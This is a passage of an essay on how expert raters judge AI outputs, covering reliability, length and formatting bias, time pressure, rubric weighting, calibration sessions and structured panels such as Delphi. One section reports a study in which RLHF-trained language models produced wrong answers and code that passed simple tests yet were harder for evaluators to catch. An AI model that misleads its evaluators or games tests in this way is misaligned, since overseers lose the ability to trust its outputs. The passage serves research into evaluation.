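The number of assessments rises quickly as more experts rate each response. Having 11 psychiatrists rate all 360 responses would take 3,960 assessments of eight factors each, compared with 1,080 in the original study. Work like the GDPval tasks might need fewer experts, but each judgement takes longer. If one grader's reliability were 0.42, the highest value possible after correcting for chance, three graders would reach 0.68 and six would be enough for 0.80. Six graders would spend more than six hours between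 them on a single comparison.

Some researchers use panels of about this size. For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. They averaged the 8 to 10 ratings each session received and used that average as the standard for testing automated graders. If these experts were as reliable individually as the psychiatrists, the mean of nine ratings would have a reliability of 0.77. The ICCs of 0.33 to 0.96 in the paper measure how consistently a language model repeats its own scores, not how much the experts agree.

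Averaging works well when experts share a standard and make independent errors, because the errors tend to cancel. Each expert then agrees more with the group than with another individual. In the exam study, the average kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine.

Adding more raters doesn't average away a disagreement about standards. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a certain response a 4 for boundaries, as Rater A might, and the other half would give it a 2, as Rater C would. The average is 3 whether the panel has ten psychiatrists or a thousand. The larger panel's average is very reliable, in that another panel of the same size would get almost the same result. But on the written scale, a 3 means that the response contains a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, and neither half of the panel believes that.

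The score also depends on the mix of experts. If eight of ten psychiatrists shared Rater A's standard, the average would be 3.6, and if only two did, it would be 2.4. A safety filter that requires a 3 would pass the response with the first panel and block it with the second. The formula for the number of raters takes the mix as given, so the developer can't use it to determine which panel to recruit.

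Differences in harshness between raters leave a ranking unchanged only if they are the same for every model, and among the psychiatrists they may not have been. The psychiatrists disagreed most when rating GPT-5's responses on boundaries. Rater C gave almost everything a 2, so the disagreement was probably greatest there because Raters A and B scored GPT-5 higher than the other models. If so, a panel of raters like A and B would prefer GPT-5 on this factor, while a panel of raters like C would see hardly any difference between the four models. Adding raters of either kind would make that panel's result more precise, but someone would still have to decide whether a response that never says it comes from an AI deserves a 4 or a 2.

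## What expert preferences reward and what they miss

Even a very stable average score can reward the wrong thing. Researchers can test for this only where the right answer eventually becomes known, as it does in forecasting. For example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a ceasefire by June and writes down their reasons. Other people judge those reasons, and in June everyone learns whether the ceasefire happened.

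### Good reasons and accurate forecasts

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a forecasting tournament on world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5, on questions they had already answered themselves. The researchers kept 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They compared each forecast's score with the score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts.

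An explanation's average rating correlated with the accuracy of its forecast at only 0.07. The accuracy of a single forecast is hard to predict, because an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated with the accuracy of a single forecast at just 0.13. Disagreement between raters explains little of the low correlation. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.33 on average, and each explanation had about 11 ratings, which implies a reliability of about 0.84 for the average rating. With an unlimited number of raters, the correlation with accuracy would rise only to about 0.08.

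Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as the use of statistics or reliance on gut feeling, to see what the raters were responding to. The raters mostly liked and disliked the right things, but they misjudged how much weight to give each feature. They favoured facts and concrete reasoning, which went with accurate forecasts, and marked down gut feeling and oversimplification, which went with inaccurate ones. Length (the square root of the word count) correlated with ratings at 0.62 and with accuracy at −0.03. In a regression that included length and the 50 patterns common enough to analyse, length had the largest weight in predicting ratings. Extreme confidence had almost no weight in predicting ratings, but it had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, and that weight was negative.

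A statistical model then combined the GPT-4o scores into one number for each explanation. The table compares that number with the human ratings, in the tournament and in a separate study whose questions resolved in summer 2025.

| Correlation with accuracy | Tournament | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, one forecast | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o patterns, one forecast | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Human ratings, a forecaster's average | 0.40 | 0.33 |
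| GPT-4o patterns, a forecaster's average | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The tournament figures are unfair to the raters because GPT-4o saw both the probability and the explanation, while the raters saw only the explanation. One of the most useful patterns was whether the forecast fitted the reasons given for it, which the raters could not judge without seeing the forecast. The instructions also told raters to reward the use of a training checklist, and a longer explanation can cover more of it. In the 2025 study, people instead rated how much an explanation helped them update their own forecast, and their ratings predicted single forecasts slightly better than the GPT-4o patterns did.

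In both datasets, ratings predicted a forecaster's accuracy much better than the accuracy of a single forecast, because averaging over ten or more forecasts removes much of the effect of luck. This is encouraging for developers, who also want to judge a model from many outputs. Within the tournament, however, ratings of single explanations only separated the weak from the rest. Accuracy rose with rating across the lowest-rated third and then levelled off. If the same holds for model outputs, experts can reject a poor model more reliably than they can choose between two good ones.

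### Preferring a considerate partner

People who work with a model may want things from it other than accuracy, which is the only aim in a forecasting tournament. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people recruited online played a game with AI partners. The person and the AI both caught moving targets worth up to 15 points, and the stated goal was the highest possible team score. Each person tried two of five partners, once with few targets on the screen and once with many, and chose a favourite each time.

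One partner, called Ignorant, ignored the human when planning the most valuable route and often caught targets that the human was chasing. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored highest, yet people chose it in only 20% of pairings. Another partner, called Omit, planned the same way but avoided any target the human was already heading for. Its teams scored almost as much, and people chose it in 65% of pairings.

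Mayer and colleagues then tried to predict each choice. Measures from the game, such as the two players' scores and the number of stolen targets, predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' answers to eight questions, such as whether the partner was fun to play with, predicted 84% of choices when targets were scarce and 81% when they were plentiful. The comparison favors the questionnaire, because people filled it in at about the same time as they chose, and calling one partner more fun is close to restating the choice. Still, neither player's score noticeably affected people's choices, though they preferred partners whose score was close to their own.

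Choosing Omit over Ignorant lost the team almost no points, so it is hard to call a mistake. When targets were scarce, the most popular partner, chosen in 67% of pairings, went for the least valuable targets and left the best ones to the human. That preference is harder to judge. Mayer and colleagues suggest Ignorant or Omit for anyone who cares mainly about points, so by the stated goal many participants chose badly. But everyone received $5 for taking part, and wanting to contribute is a good reason to choose a partner in a game.

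The participants were not specialists, and a specialist's preference often affects other people. Suppose a radiologist prefers a model that leaves the interesting scans to her. If she would switch off a model she disliked, her preference matters to patients too, because they don't benefit from an accurate model she doesn't use. If she would use either model, patients are worse off when she is given the less accurate one. A hospital can ask radiologists which model they would rather work with, but it should measure separately which one finds more tumours.

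### Length and formatting

Specialists also seem to favour long answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers physicians' questions. The comparison used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians took part. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and said which was better on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

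The main result is each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. Feng and colleagues found that every system, including GPT-5.5, had a positive win difference on accuracy and completeness in the comparisons where it wrote the longer answer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may account for part of its poor result. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because all three wrote answers of similar length.

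The study did not vary length experimentally, so the physicians, like SciArena's voters, may have rewarded what the longer answers contained. That would justify higher ratings for completeness, but it justifies higher ratings for accuracy less well, because adding true details doesn't make the rest of an answer more accurate, and each added statement could be wrong. Some physicians may have counted an important omission as an inaccuracy, and some may have taken detail as a sign of knowledge. Ratings of source quality depended least on length; each system's win difference kept the same sign whether its answer was longer or shorter.

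Formatting matters more when the output is a document. In the GDPval comparisons of professional work, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, and its work beat or tied the human professional's 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it excelled in appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 in accuracy, such as correct calculations. When GPT-5 lost, formatting errors were the most common reason.

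Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to inspect its files as images before handing them in. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. They also prompted GPT-5 to check for correctness and be less wordy, so better formatting may have produced only part of the gain.

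These graders may have been right to care about appearance, since a client may reject a report covered in black squares. But layout is easy to fix, while a wrong calculation may go unnoticed. A firm with staff to tidy its documents might do better with GPT-5, even though the professionals preferred Claude's work overall. The firm would need separate judgements of accuracy and appearance to find out.

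### Confident tone and recognised origin

Experts say they value honesty about uncertainty. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged a system that answered questions about scholarly papers, and most preferred it to admit that it couldn't answer rather than make an unreliable attempt. But in the forecasting tournament, raters hardly penalised extreme confidence, although it was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast. This may be partly because only GPT-4o was shown the number, and an explanation can read much the same whether the forecast is 80% or 99%. A better test would give experts a hesitant and a confident version of the same answer, with the same facts.

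An expert may also recognise which model wrote an answer. Feng and colleagues hid the systems' names and displayed all answers in the same layout, but regular users of OpenEvidence might still recognise its style. About half the physicians had an OpenEvidence account. Those without one also preferred OpenEvidence, though less strongly. This difference doesn't measure recognition alone, since some physicians may have opened an account because they already liked that kind of answer.

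The source of the questions may matter more, because OpenEvidence's own users had asked them, and a tool should do well on the questions people bring to it. Feng and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence on several measures. That study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service, and 12 physicians scored each answer separately. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. The researchers, who are not affiliated with the company, agreed the plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

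*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) gives some evidence against a large effect of recognition. Participants compared answers by language models with answers by licensed therapists. They guessed the author correctly 45–60% of the time, versus 16% by chance. Those who guessed correctly still rated the models' answers higher. This doesn't rule out an effect, since people who are good at spotting a model's style may also like it more. Researchers could test for one by attaching the same name to randomly chosen answers, some of them by other authors.

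### Specialists and lay judges

Few studies show the same outputs to specialists and lay people. The mental-health study did, with therapists and general users as judges, and participants rated the models' answers higher on every quality they judged. The result gives no sign that expertise changed which answers were preferred. But the qualities all concerned supportive communication, which a lay reader can judge as well as a therapist. An answer can also be supportive without being effective, and the researchers note that people remained unsure whether the models' answers would work in therapy.

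It isn't obvious that the expert's view should count for more on empathy. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the crowdworkers' scores were closer than the experts' to the recipients' own. A recipient knows whether a message felt supportive, though not whether its advice was sound.

Experts and lay readers are more likely to prefer different answers when spotting a flaw takes specialist knowledge. One of the ten experts in *An Expert Schema* noticed that an answer had combined two states that can't occur together. A lay reader would probably have found it clear. Citations may be another example, since SciArena's researchers penalised bad ones and Search Arena's users didn't, but the two groups judged different answers. To isolate the effect of expertise, a developer could ask lawyers and lay readers to compare the same pairs of legal memos, or programmers and lay readers to compare the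 same pairs of computer programs. In some pairs, the better-written item would contain a serious error.

### Too little time to check

Experts can miss errors they know enough to spot if they don't have time to look for them. The physicians in the OpenEvidence study spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison. The example pair of answers in the paper is about 600 words long, which takes about 150 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If that pair is typical, many physicians must have skimmed the answers, and few can have looked anything up.

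About two-thirds of the physicians also saw no citations, yet the survey asked which answer had the more authoritative sources. That question produced OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points. An answer's text can name a guideline, so these physicians had some basis for judging, but they couldn't see what the sources were or whether those sources supported the claims.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how many errors people approve when time is short. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. A language model had chosen one answer and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), which would take 16 minutes to read. In a second task, ten students of computing and electronic engineering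 had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

Wen and colleagues tested each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements on this task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to catch.

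| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | All judgements in error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41% → 65% | 43% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | up 18 points | 31% → 46% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the training set-up inflated the increases. The program cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model.

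Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't affect the figures from before that training, when evaluators with limited time already approved more than 40% of the wrong answers to questions about passages. The figures from after training still show what can happen when a developer rewards a model for sounding correct but gives it no way to answer correctly.

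The evaluators in that study were not specialists in the subjects of the passages. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists by asking PhD-level researchers to check claims in long reports that AI agents had written after searching the literature. Each researcher had published in the area, proposed the research questions, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They also knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

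A quarter of the claims were such tests, with answers that Huang and colleagues already knew. Four in five of these were false. The team had made the false claims by taking real sentences from reports and adding a realistic error, such as dropping a qualification or reversing cause and effect. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although rejecting every claim would have been correct about 80% of the time. If any rejection of a false claim counted as correct, the specialists must have accepted between 24% and 49% of the false claims, depending on how they did on the true ones.

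Checking one claim in such a report can take hours, and each report had about 40 claims, so an expert has to decide what to leave unchecked. The ten experts in *An Expert Schema* all compared the system's answers with the papers in question, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct, and the others found wrong citations by accident.

### What help recovers

Huang and colleagues got much better results by changing the specialists' task. An AI checker searched the literature and gave its own verdict on each claim, with evidence. When its verdict differed from the current label, the specialist compared the reasons for each and kept the one with the stronger reasons. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the test claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%.

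Two explanations fit this rise. The evidence may have saved the specialists hours of searching, so they could apply their knowledge to the judgments that needed it. Or they may have deferred to a checker that was usually right, in which case their accuracy would fall when the checker made a convincing mistake. A developer could distinguish the two by including some wrong verdicts with plausible evidence and counting how many the specialists accept.

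Other kinds of help had less effect. When Feng and colleagues showed a third of their physicians the citations as well as the text, the order of the general-purpose models changed on some questions, but OpenEvidence still came first. A list of sources is of limited use to someone who has only two minutes and can't open them in that time.

The students who judged programs could write and run their own tests, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 per program, all with simple inputs. The training had rewarded programs for passing this kind of test, and some of the resulting programs passed every test the students wrote but failed on harder inputs. The students would have caught more errors if the developer had supplied difficult tests in advance.

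If experts miss the same share of each model's errors, the model with fewer errors still looks better, but by a smaller margin. The ranking can reverse when one model's errors are harder to see. Suppose experts catch 59% of model A's errors and 35% of model B's, the rates for passages before and after training with the task-specific reward. If A is wrong 20% of the time and B 30%, the experts will find errors in about 12% of A's answers and 10.5% of B's, and will prefer B. To guard against this, a developer can pay someone to check a small random sample of each model's approved answers without a time limit.

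## Calibration, rubrics and structured panels

Rechecking a sample of approved answers reveals experts' mistakes. A developer can also try to prevent mistakes and needless disagreement by training the experts together beforehand, giving them a list of criteria, or controlling how they exchange opinions.

### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, raters learn to apply a scale the same way. They usually score the same few items alone, discuss where their scores differ and try again on new items. In *I code or AI code* (2026), eight raters took a course on a manual for scoring preschool classrooms, then scored the same five videos. Each received individual feedback, and a trainer led a group discussion. Two randomly assigned raters then scored each of the other 77 videos, and the weighted kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

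Researchers need to measure agreement both before and after a calibration session to tell whether the session improved it. The ten annotators in *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) classified three batches of 50 documents. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88. The batches contained different documents, so the last may have been easier, but a rise this large suggests that the sessions helped.

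*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar measurements for judgements of language models. Seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology scored replies to people seeking mental-health support on 20 attributes, such as whether a reply solves the user's problem for them instead of exploring it. Three experts had written the scoring scheme and agreed on reference scores. The trainees rated one set of replies, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then rated another set. The table shows how often each trainee matched the experts.

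| Trainee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workshop | 81% | 77% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| After the workshop | 83% | 80% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 76% | 69% |

Badawi and colleagues dropped the seventh trainee and report an average gain of 4.6 percentage points for the rest. With all seven included, the average is 3.8. Each trainee gave about 400 scores per round, so chance could move one person's result by five or six points. The trainees who started lowest tended to gain the most, which could mean that they learned from the workshop or that they were unlucky in the first round. A second group that rated both sets without a workshop would have helped separate the workshop's effect from the effects of practice and any difference in difficulty between the sets. Training was cheap, however, with onboarding and workshops taking 15 of the project's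 218 hours of human work and $1,500 of its $10,528 cost.

Agreement can remain low after calibration, as it did among the psychiatrists who had practised together for 90 minutes. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three contractors scored 209 recordings of a customer-service voice agent on eight qualities. They attended a calibration meeting and received written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5, but Krippendorff's alpha still ranged from −0.15 to 0.08.

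Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to scores bunched at the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to agree about, but this can't be the whole explanation. One contractor's average score for clarity of speech was 3.74 and another's was 4.85, so they were applying different standards. For audio quality during interruptions, alpha was only 0.05 even though the average score was 3.2, well below the top of the scale. Sayyad and colleagues also point out that over 90% of scores for clarity of speech were within a point of each other, but that figure compares an automated grader with the contractors' average, so it doesn't show that the contractors agreed among themselves.

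University instructors had similar difficulty with student research proposals in *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026). Some marked the first proposals together and attended weekly calibration sessions, while others received a recorded session and talked to experienced colleagues. Across 36 criteria, alpha averaged 0.20. Many criteria nearly always received the same mark, which lowers alpha, so Zyska and colleagues also report raw agreement with partial credit for near misses. This was 97% for form and structure but 62% for methodology. A calibration session can teach instructors the rules for form and structure more easily than it can get them to agree on what counts as a good method.

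### From criteria to a score

A rubric divides a broad preference into criteria that an expert can judge one at a time. Each criterion has a weight, and a common way to combine them is

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a toddler's fever, and a paediatrician marks two answers.

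| Criterion | Clinical weights | Equal weights | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose for the child's weight | 5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Lists the signs that need a doctor | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses words a parent would understand | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Responds to the parent's worry | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |

With the clinical weights, A scores 9/13 (69%) and B scores 8/13 (62%). With equal weights, A scores 50% and B scores 75%. The paediatrician's eight judgements are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because the weights do.

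The number of criteria on a subject also acts as a weight. If a rubric writer splits "uses words a parent would understand" into five separate checks on vocabulary and sentence length, style can outweigh the dose even if each check has a low weight. This matters in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks such as reading blueprints and producing reports. Its 200 tasks have 14,284 criteria with weights from 1 to 5. Only 4.7% of the criteria have a weight of 5, and these carry about 9% of the total weight, while those with weights of 1 and 2 together carry 28%.

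A weighted sum also lets many minor strengths offset one dangerous mistake. Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) tried to prevent this in *WHBench*, which scores answers about women's health on a 23-criterion rubric. An answer loses 5 points if it contains unsafe advice and gains 6 if it doesn't, while most other criteria count for less. They write that these weights prevent a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well.

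Under the rubric's scoring formula, an answer that gives unsafe advice can still be labelled "correct", which requires a score of 80%. Raw scores run from −58 to 92, a range of 150 points, and unsafe advice lowers the score by 11 points. An unsafe answer that meets every other criterion therefore scores 93%. It would still score 82% if it also reached the wrong main conclusion and contained a factual error.

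Average scores can hide the same problem. An automated grader gave GPT-5.4 an average of 66.8% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 64.7%, but found unsafe advice or a dangerous omission in 47.5% of GPT-5.4's answers and 32.6% of Gemini's. A clinic that cares most about safety would probably choose Gemini. A simple remedy is to fail any answer that contains unsafe advice, whatever else it gets right.

### Asking only what can be checked

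Experts can agree almost perfectly when a rubric leaves them little to interpret. For each of 50 MKA tasks, Singh and colleagues had three specialists independently mark an AI-generated file. On average, pairs of specialists agreed on 99.8% of criteria, weighted by importance. Agreement by chance would have been about 58%.

Agreement in the GDPval comparisons of whole pieces of work was 70.8% by essentially the same measure. The tasks differed, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked. Each MKA criterion states the value, tolerance or property that the file should have. Two surveyors may disagree about which of two reports is better and still agree about whether a table lists the right five buildings. Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity for this reason. They tested only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so the MKA agreement figure may not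 apply to minor formatting checks.

Much of the judgement is made when the rubric is written. For each task, one professional spent three to eight hours gathering the files, solving the task and writing the criteria, and a second reviewed the result. The 99.8% shows that other specialists can mark with the finished rubric, but not that they would have chosen the same criteria or weights. Researchers could test this by having two specialists separately write rubrics for the same task, then checking whether the same model scores best under both.

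HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, leaves more to the grader's judgment. Physicians wrote its criteria, most of them each for a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied them to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. The median summary had 12 criteria. About 70% of the criteria described content to include, and the rest described content to avoid.

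Another 34 criteria apply across many conversations. OpenAI had several physicians mark answers against these and reported that they agreed 55–75% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the 60,896 verdicts. Each case was one answer marked on one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. That makes kappa a little under 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

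Making lenient and strict physicians more alike would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in leniency account for only 2.4% of the variance in the HealthBench verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variance to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the quality of each answer, so some of the 81.8% must come from differences in answer quality that physicians agree on.

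Their most useful finding for a developer is that missing information was associated with more disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some conversations as lacking context or ambiguously worded. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high for these as for conversations without any uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Supplying a patient's age and medication may therefore reduce disagreement more than avoiding hard medical questions, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

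Evaluative wording, such as asking whether advice is "appropriate", was associated with slightly more disagreement, but it explained only about 1% of the variation. This need not conflict with the MKA result, because three language models classified about 70% of the HealthBench criteria as evaluative, so the data can't show how much agreement would rise if physicians had to check only stated facts.

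Clinicians can also agree on safety, which requires more interpretation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk. Their chance-corrected agreement across five dimensions was 0.77, far higher than the psychiatrists'. But the statistics and scales differ, and the chatbots may have varied more in quality, so the wording of the criteria may not explain the higher agreement.

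### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only the criteria its author thought of. Experts probably can't list all their requirements for an answer in advance, any more than they can for a model. If a report meets all 70 criteria but doesn't state its main finding until page 12, a specialist who notices has nowhere on the rubric to record the problem.

Rubrics can also miss errors that arise only from a combination of recommendations. A chatbot might recommend two drugs, each suitable for the patient's condition and each at the right dose. If the drugs interact badly and no criterion covers interactions, the answer gets full marks.

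A developer can look for such gaps by asking experts for an overall preference as well as the individual verdicts. When an expert prefers the lower-scoring answer, the developer should ask why. The expert may have noticed a missing criterion or think a weight is wrong. With enough comparisons, the developer could also estimate the weights from the experts' choices, as metric elicitation does for a classifier's errors, instead of asking a committee to set them.

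### Panels built for estimating facts

While rubrics fix the question in advance, structured panels control how experts influence each other. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without a meeting, where senior or forceful people may dominate. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, such as the median, the spread and the reasons for unusual answers, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually takes the median as the group's answer.

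In an early Delphi experiment, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last. The experiment couldn't show whether the final estimates were more accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that did measure accuracy or quality. Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

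The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion. Experts first research the question and privately give their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then see each other's anonymised answers and discuss them. A facilitator encourages counterarguments and clears up different readings of the question, but does not push for consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

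Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 participants in eight groups, who estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers scored the estimates after the events had happened. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved them further, partly by removing ambiguity from the questions.

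Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have proved reliable. Alongside the real questions, experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's range about twice. Suppose it falls outside eight times, four on each side, and the other twelve answers are split evenly above and below the median. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly only about 0.6% of the time, so the expert's calibration score is 0.006. The analyst multiplies this by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

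Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 applications of the model. They weighted experts by their performance on most of the seed questions and tested the weights on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 applications on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions, so the advantage came from narrower ranges.

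### What carries over to preferences

The evidence for these panels comes mostly from questions whose answers researchers could eventually look up. Whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle has no such answer, so the easiest parts of each method to borrow are those that don't depend on one. Collecting private verdicts before discussion, hiding who said what, and checking that everyone understands the question the same way should all help when experts judge outputs.

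Performance weights can apply to the factual part of a judgement. A developer could plant errors in some answers, as Huang and colleagues did with their test claims, and give the experts who find them more weight on accuracy. But a physician who catches every wrong dose isn't necessarily a better judge of tone. Treating the majority's preference as the correct answer to a seed question wouldn't solve this, because it would reward experts for agreeing with the majority.

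It therefore helps to split a disagreement into beliefs and values. In the mental-health study, raters A and C disagreed about whether a response must say that it comes from an AI. They might have different beliefs about whether such a reminder makes users more likely to seek professional help. A trial could test that, and a Delphi or IDEA panel could estimate the effect in the meantime. If the psychiatrists still disagreed after seeing the result, the remaining dispute would be about how much honesty matters for its own sake, which a panel can clarify but not settle.

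### Persuasion or conformity

Suppose ten physicians split seven to three on which of two answers is better, then discuss it and vote ten to zero. We can't tell from the final vote whether the three learned about a drug interaction they had missed or got tired of being outnumbered.

Delphi's anonymity removes pressure from named colleagues, but each expert still sees what most of the others think. Bolger and colleagues found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on how panellists changed their forecasts (*Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts or does it simply induce consensus amongst judgmental forecasters?*, 2011).

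Badawi and colleagues' workshop gives some evidence that discussion raises agreement about AI outputs, but does not show how. Their trainees' scores moved closer to those of the experts who had written the scoring scheme. The trainees may have found the experts' reasons convincing, or they may have learned which scores the experts wanted. The difference hardly matters if the aim is to apply one scheme consistently. It does matter to a developer who wants seven independent preferences, because raters who had only learned the expected scores would be repeating the experts' view.

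*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) shows more clearly that coders can agree with each other without being right. Coders read pairs of Chinese government directives and decided whether the later one continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier policy, or was irrelevant to it. Two new coders trained with a written guide and 90 worked examples, which showed earlier coders' labels and the reasons for the correct one, then independently labelled 30 difficult pairs. They agreed with each other on 20 pairs (kappa 0.52), but one matched the original reference labels on only five pairs and the other on only four.

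The reference labels came from an earlier, looser rule, under which two directives were irrelevant only if their subjects were clearly different. Under the new guide, directives were related only if they belonged to the same programme or policy. Gas regulations from two different cities would probably be related under the earlier rule but are irrelevant under the new one. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the coders' agreement shows only that people can learn the stricter rule, and doesn't show that the rule is better.

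Chang and colleagues later found better evidence that didn't depend on how many coders agreed. They checked which government had issued each directive, since one prefecture can't revise another's policy, and changed three of the 30 reference labels to "irrelevant" as a result. Both coders had already labeled all three pairs irrelevant. The figures imply that the coders had jointly called 12 pairs irrelevant, so the check supports them on a quarter of those pairs and doesn't settle the other nine.

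Experts' judgments can also shift toward those of whoever is running the study. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three reviewers judged 100 answers to clinical questions, using written instructions instead of a planned practice session. Kappa was 0.36 between the two reviewers who were not authors and 0.43 to 0.49 for the pairs that included an author. The paper describes this gap as consistent with influence by the author, but with only 100 answers it could also be due to chance.

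A shared explanation can have a similar effect. Annotators in *Closing the Loop* (2023) looked for undisclosed advertising in social media posts, and those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT agreed with each other more. The explanations may have helped them notice evidence they would otherwise have missed. But agreement can also rise because everyone reads the same wrong explanation and makes the same mistake.

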